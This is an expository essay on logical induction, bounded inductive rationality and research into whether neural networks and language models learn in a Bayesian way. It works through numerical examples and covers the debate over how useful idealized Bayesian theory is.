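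Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of sentences about the digits of π. The nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit is a 7, and the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, gives that digit's position. In the function's usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The sentences are easy to state, but the theorem prover takes an enormous time to settle the later ones.

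Assume that the traders can't detect any pattern in these digits. More exactly, no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of the sentences in which the long-run proportion of 7s differs from one tenth. Nobody has proved this about π, though its digits look random.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing each new sentence at $0.15. A trader with $1 sells shares, receiving $0.15 for each and owing $1 if the digit is a 7, so it has to set aside $0.85 of its own money per share. It stakes a third of its money on one digit, waits until the theorem prover settles it, and then bets on a new one. If the digit isn't a 7, its money grows by about 5.9%. If it is, the trader loses a third. Ten typical bets include one 7 and multiply the money by

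1.0588^9 × 2/3 ≈ 1.115.

After 1,000 typical bets, the trader has turned its dollar into about $54,000 without ever risking more than the original dollar. So a logical inductor can't keep the price at $0.15. The trader has to wait for bets to settle because an unsettled bet counts as a possible loss, and betting on every digit at once would soon exceed any budget.

A simplified market with two traders shows how profits move the price. The first trader treats $0.10 as the fair price and has a weight of 1/4. The second treats $0.50 as fair and has a weight of 1/16. Each trader buys one share for every cent the market price is below its fair price and sells one for every cent above. At $0.18, the first trader sells 8 shares and the second buys 32. Multiplied by the weights, these orders become 2 shares sold and 2 bought, so they cancel and $0.18 is the day's price.

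But only a tenth of the digits are 7s, so the optimist overpays by about $0.08 a share. As its losses approach its budget, the program scales its orders down towards zero. The orders in the market then cancel out at a price close to $0.10. A Bayesian mixture similarly shifts weight to the hypotheses that predict best. Garrabrant and colleagues see their algorithm as a version of Solomonoff's approach for uncertainty about logic. In the full market, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $0.10. Much later, when the theorem prover reaches the digit, the sentence's price moves to $0 or $1.

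### What follows from the criterion

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging forever, a trader could profit from the swings, as in Doob's argument. Such swings are therefore impossible, whereas a Bayesian only assigns them probability 0.

The limits are also coherent. Every theorem has limit 1, every refutable sentence has limit 0, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits. A much simpler method would also get the provable sentences right in the end by pricing everything at $0 and changing a sentence's price to $1 when its proof appears.

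A logical inductor does better because it learns patterns before the individual cases are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. We can still prove it for each input n by running the program, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. If the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below $0.95 on day n, a trader could buy a share each time and profit once the proof was found. So the price on day n tends to $1, however long the proof takes. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to about $1, while nobody yet knows which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the English mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

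A logical inductor is calibrated too, at least in the long run. If it keeps pricing sentences near $0.80, and the proportion of truths among those eventually settled approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. But the proportion may never approach a limit. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π determines whether a whole block is true or false. A credence of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But after a block of a million truths, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a block of ten million falsehoods may come next. The prices still tend to $0.50, even though the proportion of truths so far is far from 50% most of the time.

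If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price went to $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when it fell below $0.50, another below $0.25, and so on, collecting unlimited shares for less than $1 in total. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, those shares could all still be worth $1. Starting from pure logic, a logical inductor also gives positive credence to all the standard axioms of set theory being true together, if they are consistent.

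A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has fewer than a million symbols, or a trillion, or any other number that a program can compute. But however long it runs, it never becomes nearly certain that no such proof exists at all. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if a method's beliefs are coherent in the limit and a program can approach them, the method can't also become certain of a general law whenever it sees every instance confirmed, though many people would want it to.

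### Why the impossibility proof doesn't apply

The proof against coherent computable reasoners relied on a procedure that could confirm when a credence was above 0. A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent but uncomputable. A program can compute only the daily prices, which are incoherent, and a price of $0.30 today may still fall to $0. The program can therefore never confirm that a limiting price is above 0, so the procedure cannot continue.

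No program can calculate how long the prices take to settle, either. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then determine whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that falls outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. If the sentence is unprovable, its price has a limit below $1, so the second search would eventually succeed. One of the two searches would therefore always give us an answer, but no program can determine which sentences are provable in theories of this strength.

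The limiting prices can also serve as a prior for ordinary data if we add symbols for a sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. On any sequence, this prior loses at most a fixed number of bits more than the universal prior M. It sometimes does strictly better, because it gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode consistent completions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. However, M's probabilities can be computably approximated from below, whereas the limiting prices are only limit computable.

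### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Sentences of arithmetic can describe programs, including the one that sets a logical inductor's prices. The inductor learns to price statements about its own current prices with an error that shrinks towards zero. It can be uncertain whether a price is above or below a threshold when the two are extremely close, much as Christiano's coherent reasoner could know its own credences only to within a margin.

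That uncertainty lets it avoid paradoxes. One example is the series of sentences "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.80". If the price were clearly lower, traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price therefore tends to $0.80 and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

The paradox becomes Putnam's diagonal argument when $0.80 is replaced with $0.50. Each sentence is true exactly when its price is below $0.50, so on day n the reasoner never gives the right answer a credence above 1/2. The right answers form a computable pattern, since a program can calculate the prices and compare them with $0.50. A logical inductor never learns this pattern, and the traders can't either because they can't calculate the prices precisely enough in the time they have.

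In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) ask whether such a reasoner can also trust its future beliefs. Its current credence in a sentence comes to match its expected future credence, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. But this isn't enough for trust, because a reasoner with credence 0.5 in a sentence might be certain that it will later believe the sentence if it is false and disbelieve it if it is true. Its expected future credence would still be 0.5.

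A stronger result rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later have a credence above 0.95 in some sentence, then on that supposition its present credence is at least about 0.95. The supposition has to be slightly imprecise about the future credence, because a reasoner given its exact future credence in a paradoxical sentence could work out whether the sentence was true and would be right to disagree with its future self. The result concerns the reasoner's trust in its own calculations, and it doesn't answer Christensen's worry about a drug that disrupts them.

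### What the theory leaves out

All of these guarantees are about the long run. We could set every price to $0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because finitely many bad days can't give a trader unlimited profit. So the criterion by itself doesn't rule out any price tomorrow for a bet on a digit of π.

The program is also far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it must consider every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. With 300 sentences there may be 2^300 combinations, and it may have to test a vast number of lists. The traders work within modest time limits, but the program that sets the prices has no such limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical, and acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor.

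The program also doesn't select which sentences to work on. The bettor who needs one digit of π would have to wait while the program assigned probabilities to whatever sentences its traders mentioned. Logical induction doesn't address Savage's original question from 1967, which was whether a calculation is worth the effort.

Two other old problems remain open. The first concerns counterpossibles, which are questions about what would follow if something impossible were true. For example, a mathematician can sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, a certain kind of elliptic curve would exist. A logical inductor's conditional credences are ratios of prices, and both prices go to $0 once the supposition is refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues set the ratio to 1 when both prices are exactly $0, which makes every conclusion certain. The second problem is whether a logical inductor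 gives a new theory proper credit for old evidence, such as Mercury's orbit, and they are unsure whether it does.

### Testing decisions as well as beliefs

Logical induction sets prices but doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

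A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis that predicts higher rewards than its own estimates, it must keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

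Suppose in each round the agent can either take a sure payment or bet on a remote binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the sure payment changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. That amount is always paid, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimates are at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis passes its tests too, as do hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

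The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or the sure payment, whichever is higher. Because it can't keep overestimating, it has to earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet when the sure payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. In standard Bayesian decision theory, the only recommendation is to calculate the digit.

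Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an offer that depends on the agent's own choice. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A here, and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its choice in advance and then prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. The bounded agent avoids this contradiction. Whenever it tests a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for choosing B, it chooses B and gets 0. It can make these tests increasingly rare, say in rounds 10, 100 and 1,000, so that they barely reduce its average reward, and take the 0.5 in the other rounds.

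The agent also learns to earn at least as much as it would from any option that guarantees a fixed reward. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition, so the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it.

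This theory shares some limits with logical induction. The agent must eventually bet sensibly on digits of π, but it may bet badly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent also seeks only the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. This makes the requirement to keep testing hypotheses risky outside repeated bets, because the agent may have to try an action that a hypothesis recommends to find out that it does permanent damage.

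## From 2021: whether neural networks learn as ideal Bayesians do

A logical inductor is far too slow to use. Neural networks make predictions quickly, but no theorem about rational belief guided their design. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that large language models such as GPT-3 nevertheless behave like Bayesian reasoners. These models learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text.

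Xie and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt and the model does the same task on a new case. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change. Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn this way, so it was unclear where the ability came from.

### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

Suppose we train a network on records of coin tosses. For each record we pick a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the network estimates the probability that each toss will be heads from the tosses before it. Out of 1.2 million records, about 100,000 will begin heads, heads, tails, and about 60,000 of those will continue with heads.

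Training adjusts the weights to reduce the logarithmic loss. After this opening, the best probability for heads is 0.6, and a network that gives it loses about 0.971 bits on average. A network that used the raw frequency of heads, 2/3, would lose about 0.985 bits, and one that always answered 1/2 would lose 1 bit. Laplace's rule, the Bayesian prediction for an even prior over the chance of heads, also gives 0.6.

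The same reasoning works for any mixture of sources. A Bayesian whose prior gives each source its share of the training data achieves the lowest possible average loss. A network's extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that Bayesian's predictions and the network's, averaged over the records.

This is a good reason to expect some resemblance, but training can favor the Bayesian prediction only very weakly. In this example, predicting the raw frequency gives a loss only 0.014 bits higher than the right answer does, and an opening that appears once in a billion records adds almost nothing to the average loss. The argument also assumes that the network can make the Bayesian prediction and that training will lead it to do so. Even a network that predicts 0.6 could be counting heads and applying Laplace's formula, without representing any hypothesis about the coin.

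### Finding the task in the prompt

Xie and colleagues propose that a language model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a "latent concept", or hidden theme, that they share. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the concept might be "capital city" or "largest city", since both fit these examples equally well. Suppose the two concepts start out equally likely, and each produces its own answer 90% of the time and the other's 5% of the time. If the next pair is Canada and Ottawa, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of "capital city". When the prompt then gives Turkey, the probability of Ankara is about 0.86, up from about 0.48 before the Canadian example.

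The theory assumes that each training document comes from one of many hidden Markov models, so a network has to infer which one produced the document to predict it well. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial data set to test this. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned from examples in the prompt. LSTMs, an older type that processes one item at a time, did too, so the ability does not depend on the transformer's particular design.

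Two of their other findings fit the ideal Bayesian account less well. Larger networks were better at in-context learning than smaller ones, even when their training loss was the same. Prompts that string examples together don't look like ordinary training documents, so two networks can predict the documents equally well but handle the prompts differently. The order of the examples also changed the results, and in some cases a network did better with no examples than with a few.

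Later theorists asked how quickly such learning could work. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an upper bound of log(N)/τ on the error, where N is the number of components in a mixture and τ is the length of the context. This has the same form as the bound on Solomonoff's mixture, divided by the length of the context. With 1,024 equally weighted sources and a context of 100 items, the bound is 0.1 bits per prediction.

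### The martingale test

Checking whether a language model follows Bayes' theorem is hard because nobody knows what prior the model is supposed to have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes, 2024) used a test that works for any prior.

After two heads and one tail, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another head would raise this to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The average after the next toss, using the rule's own probabilities, is

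0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses carries no information gives heads the same probability on the fourth toss as on the fifth. Their forecast for the fourth toss must therefore equal the average forecast they expect to make for the fifth after seeing the fourth. This test applies the martingale property from Doob's proof to forecasts. A predictor fails it if it gives heads a probability of 0.6 now but would give 0.75 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, because its expected next forecast is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

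We can run the test on a language model by giving it a record, letting it generate many continuations from its own predictions, and checking whether the average forecast drifts. Falck and colleagues did three experiments of this general kind and found violations. They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank with more data as a Bayesian's would. For a Laplacean reasoner who has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.115 after 16 tosses, 0.061 after 64 and 0.031 after 256, so it roughly halves each time the data quadruple. The models' uncertainty did not follow the Bayesian pattern, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' in-context learning was not Bayesian.

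A model that always answered 0.5 would pass the test while learning nothing, so passing would have shown little. Failing is more informative, but what it shows depends on the assumption about order. Suppose a reasoner believes that someone is tossing one of two coins, whose chances of heads are 0.9 and 0.1, and switches coins between tosses with probability 0.2. Recent tosses then count for more than earlier ones, and perfect conditionalization gives the following forecasts.

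| Record | Coin never swapped | Coin swapped with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The second reasoner also fails the martingale test. After heads, heads, tails, its forecast is 0.39, but its average forecast one toss later is 0.44, because it expects the coin to change. So a language model that gives too much weight to recent examples might be updating badly, or it might be updating well on the belief that the situation changes, as the subject of internet text often does. A prompt can include a statement that the coin is always the same, but the model may not give that statement full weight.

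If we know that order is irrelevant, we can present the same examples in several orders and average the forecasts. For the three orders of two heads and a tail, a network might give heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65, which average to the correct 0.6. Ten different examples have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice we would have to sample a few. Even when the average is correct, the individual forecasts may not be Bayesian, and a user normally gets only one of them.

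### Small networks with a known right answer

Researchers avoid the problem of the unknown prior by training small networks on data they generate themselves. In one task from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a network sees pairs from a secret one-to-one code and gives probabilities for the next symbol's partner. If the code has 20 symbols, a Bayesian who has seen five pairs gives equal probability to the 15 remaining partners, an uncertainty of log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes, so a network can't memorize them.

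Small transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact Bayesian uncertainty, and sometimes closer. They also did well at tracking the hidden state of a hidden Markov model. Simpler feed-forward networks of similar size did far worse. All the networks had the same data and a training objective that rewarded Bayesian predictions, so the difference must come from the architecture.

The important part of a transformer here is attention, an operation that compares the current item with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of information from them. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) sets a transformer's prediction beside the Bayesian formula

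p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where D is the set of examples in the context and θ a possible rule connecting x to y. The formula averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Attention averages too, but over items in the context, and the two averages can be very different. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the question is what goes with 3. A Bayesian who is sure that y is a multiple of x answers 6. A single attention step that averages the y values it has seen must answer something between 2 and 4. A transformer with several layers can do better, but that depends on what it has learned to do with them. *The Bayesian Reflex* suggests computing nearly exact Bayesian predictions for small and medium-sized problems and comparing transformers with those.

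Some networks depart from the Bayesian prediction for their own training data and do better as a result. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems and varied the number of different problems in the training set. With few problems, the networks behaved like a Bayesian who knows the training problems and is certain that the next problem will be one of them. With more than a certain number of problems, the networks behaved more like a Bayesian with a smooth prior over all such problems, including those not in the training set.

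For example, suppose every coin in training had a chance of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6, and a new coin lands heads in 9 of 10 flips. A reasoner who knows the training coins' chances gives the next head a probability of 0.59, and could never go above 0.6. Laplace's rule gives 0.83. If the new coin's chance of heads is really 0.9, Laplace's rule gives a much better answer, even though that answer is wrong by the standard of the training data.

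*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats memorizing the list and generalizing beyond it as competing strategies. On its account, training moves a network towards whichever strategy best balances low loss against low complexity, and a network partway through training can blend the two. This describes in Bayesian terms both how the network acquires its prior and how it uses it. But the preference for less complex strategies comes from the network and its training method, not from the probability axioms, which would allow the opposite preference.

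### What language models do with evidence

A large language model's training text is too varied for anyone to write down the right prior, so experiments on such models can only make narrower comparisons. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave language models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often favoured one side before seeing any tosses, and showing them tosses corrected this more than telling them the coin's bias. With enough tosses, their predictions broadly followed Bayesian updating. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to poor priors and less to faulty updates.

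This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' result, because predictions can roughly follow the Bayesian curve and still fail a strict test of consistency. A forecast that should stay at 0.60 on average but drifts to 0.62 looks fine on a graph. But such drift can build up over many steps, which matters if someone generates long continuations to measure the model's uncertainty.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian model to large language models outside toy problems. It treats a language model's output as the result of inference over latent concepts, as Xie and colleagues did, and extends this account to activation steering, in which researchers change a network's internal signals directly. In this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence and steering changes the prior.

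For instance, suppose a concept starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and each example doubles them. Its probability is about 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen, so the model's behaviour seems to change suddenly although every example had the same effect on the odds. If steering multiplies the starting odds by 32, the whole change happens five examples earlier. This prediction is useful because it covers the combined effect of steering and adding examples, which researchers can also measure separately. It doesn't require the starting odds or the strength of the evidence to be reasonable.

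A different question is whether the probabilities a language model states in words are coherent. A model can give the word "rain" a certain probability of coming next and also write "there is a 70% chance of rain", and nothing in its design forces the two numbers to agree. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested stated probabilities in 2024 with identities such as

Cr(A) + Cr(B) = Cr(A and B) + Cr(A or B).

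If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for two events, 0.3 for both and 0.7 for at least one, the first two sum to 0.9 and the last two to 1.0, but probability theory requires the sums to be equal. Zhu and Griffiths found that such violations were common and systematic in much the same ways as people's.

Coherent answers at one moment don't guarantee correct updating. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Sohaib Imran and colleagues (2025) compared how much evidence changed models' probabilities for competing claims with the change that the models' own likelihoods implied. Suppose a model gives even odds to two hypotheses, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.6 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Its odds should become 3 to 1, for a credence of 0.75 in the first hypothesis. If that credence rises only to 0.6, the model has updated in the right direction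 but not far enough. Across five families of models trained only to predict text, they found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

The way consistency is scored matters here. A model whose log odds always move a third as far as they should would correlate perfectly with the Bayesian updates, but all its posteriors would be wrong. A model can also be internally consistent without having sensible likelihoods. If the evidence favours the second hypothesis, a model that applies Bayes' theorem correctly to the numbers above will become more confident of a falsehood.

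In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could make up the difference, using a simulated travel service. In each of five rounds, a language model saw three flights, guessed which one the user would choose, and then learned the answer. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. A Bayesian program could gradually work out how much the user cared about things like price and travel time. The untrained models did far worse than that program, and many improved little after the first round.

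Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones. This worked better than training them on the user's actual choices. After one round, nobody can tell whether a user who chose a cheap, short flight cares about price or time, so the correct answers depend on information the model doesn't have yet. The program bases its guesses only on what the model has also seen. The trained models also did better on hotel recommendations and online shopping, so they hadn't just memorized facts about flights.

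Companies have since replaced the models in these experiments with much stronger ones, so the error rates are weak evidence about the systems people use now. The result about teaching is more interesting for the theory. The models became more Bayesian by imitating a Bayesian program that somebody had written with a suitable list of preferences, so this method can't work where nobody can write such a program.

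### The universal prior as a target for training

If a network's training mixture acts as its prior, one could try to choose a mixture that gives it Solomonoff's universal prior. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They trained several types of network to predict the output of random programs run on a universal machine with limited time and memory. They report promising results, including some transfer to other kinds of sequences, and suggest that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies.

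The networks can't become universal predictors in the full sense, because each one is a computable learner and Putnam's argument applies to it. Training also runs into a limit long before that, because random sampling rarely produces any particular long program. A random bit string starts with a given 10-bit program about once in 1,024 tries, but with a given 40-bit program only about once in a trillion. If a network trains on a billion sequences, its training data will probably never include the output of the 40-bit program, so how well it predicts that output depends on how it generalizes from the other sequences. The loss on a billion sequences need not reflect the weight that the universal prior gives the 40-bit program.

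Sterkenburg compares the use of the universal prior as a "gold standard" for machine learning with Carr's ideal epistemology, whose norms limited reasoners can only approximate. He then asks whether describing a network as an approximation to the ideal is informative. For any computable prediction method, however bad, we can design a universal machine that, within some finite limit, runs only that method. By the standard of that machine, the method approximates Solomonoff's, so the description fits every method that anyone could build.

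Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the universal prior amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". A supporter would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but must then choose a measure of simplicity that a computer can use. Sterkenburg thinks this is a choice of inductive bias, the assumptions that make a method succeed on some problems and fail on others, and that researchers should defend it directly.

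He discusses a study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured such a bias. They repeatedly set a network's weights at random and recorded which function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output the network computed. With seven inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions. The frequency of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard data compression method.

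Some bias of this sort is necessary for learning. Suppose a reasoner gives all 2^128 functions the same credence and learns that the output is 0 for 127 of the 128 possible inputs. Two functions remain, equally likely, so its credence that the last output is 0 is 1/2. If "always 0" instead starts with 128 times the credence of "0 except for the last input", that figure rises above 0.99. If real data tend to be simple in the same sense, the second prior will do well on them, unlike the first.

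Mingard and colleagues see a similarity to Solomonoff's theory, which also keeps every hypothesis and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight. Sterkenburg accepts that their finding may be important but doesn't think the comparison adds much to it. Mingard and colleagues found that certain networks share a bias with a certain compression method, and that this bias suits much real-world data. To understand why the networks succeed, we need to know which data the bias suits, and the universality of Solomonoff's prior doesn't help with that.

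### What would a match explain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, holds that even when nobody can compute the Bayesian answer, probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation people use instead. The AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged this view in his 2020 essay *Against strong bayesianism*.

Ngo imagines a machine that is just a giant table of the best action for every sequence of inputs it could receive in the next million years. It would behave like an ideal agent, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, since it only looks things up. He argues that a Solomonoff reasoner is similarly uninformative. It simulates every computable world, which is a different activity from thinking, even if the two would give the same answers with unlimited computing power.

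Suppose experiments show that the coin-tossing network matches Laplace's rule perfectly on every record of up to ten tosses. It might be counting heads, tracking credences over possible biases, or using a table with 2,047 entries, one for each record. All three methods give identical predictions on these records, but the table has no entry for a record of twenty tosses, while the other two methods could continue. If we then tell the network that the coin's chance of heads can only be 0.3 or 0.8, a method that tracks credences could use this information more easily than one that only applies Laplace's formula.

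One reader replied to Ngo that his argument would also rule out linear approximations, thermodynamics and the standard way of measuring an algorithm's speed, all of which use idealized limits. This is a fair objection to rejecting ideals in general. Another reader answered that we still need to check each new case, since some of the matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in the limit are useless for matrices of any practical size.

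A third reader described a case where the ideal had helped. Underneath years of patches, a large company's spelling and grammar checker was multiplying a prior by a likelihood. The code compared the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis was true with its probability if the hypothesis was false. It raised them to different powers, which the company had fitted to data, and the reader could see no good reason for the difference. The test data turned out to overlap with the training data, so the unequal powers had only seemed to work better. Fixing this improved the checker. Bayes' theorem helped the reader find the problem, but the fix also required separate test data, which an ideal reasoner would not need. Ngo makes the related point that people benefit from predicting in advance because it stops them from inventing explanations afterwards.

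Psychologists had already debated a version of this question about human minds. Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that a Bayesian model's fit to someone's behaviour is weak evidence for its particular priors and likelihoods, because different ones would probably fit just as well. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had misdescribed how researchers use such models and had not tested the approach against specific alternatives.

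A neural network that gives extra weight to recent coin tosses departs from ideal Bayesian inference if the coin stays the same, but may approximate it well if somebody keeps swapping the coin. If we choose the prior after seeing a network's behaviour, we can describe almost any network as Bayesian, which makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to refute. The experiments on small networks avoid this problem because the researchers fix the right answer in advance. They are more convincing when they also include a rival predictor, such as one that uses raw frequencies or copies the most recent example.

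Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, goes further and rejects the idea that good reasoning consists in assigning credences to propositions that are either true or false. He sets aside Bayesian methods in machine learning, but uses a neural network as an example. A network may contain a lot of knowledge about the world, but the value of one of its weights, such as 0.3, isn't a claim about the world. Ngo thinks we should judge whole models by how close they are to the truth. For example, a spherical model of the Earth is better than a flat one, though neither is exactly right.

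John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered that a Bayesian can handle vague language by treating a word's meaning as another hidden quantity, which can stay uncertain even for someone who knows every physical fact. His example is the temperature of a gas, understood as a parameter that determines how spread out the particles' velocities are. Someone who measured 20,000 independent velocity components exactly would still be unsure of the temperature by about 1%. Ngo was not persuaded. He thinks that if a friend predicts humanity will be extinct in a century, and has never thought about whether uploaded minds would count as human, there is no fact about what the prediction meant.

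Abram Demski took a position between them. He defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction, but agreed with Wentworth that the result would probably look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes. He also doubted that models are an alternative to propositions, since a computer program is a model, and propositions stating each of its bits describe it completely.

Ngo's more serious complaint is that Bayesianism explains almost nothing about where hypotheses come from. In the ideal case, each bit of evidence rules out half of the remaining possibilities. He writes that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed one usable bit towards unifying quantum theory with general relativity, they would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is in constructing a theory to test. He regards Bayesian reasoning as a special case, for problems where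 we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true.

Cole Wyeth, who worked on the grain-of-truth problem, at first doubted that Ngo's examples required anything new. Later in the same discussion, he wrote that he was increasingly convinced Bayesianism was not a complete theory of intelligence, partly because an agent inside the world may never have the truth among its hypotheses. He still favours the Bayesian approach where someone can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth.

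For a trained network, that set comes from the training data, the architecture and the training method. If we train the coin network only on coins that never change, training does not reward it for learning what a swapped coin looks like. We could add records of swapped coins to the training data, but we would have to think of that ourselves.
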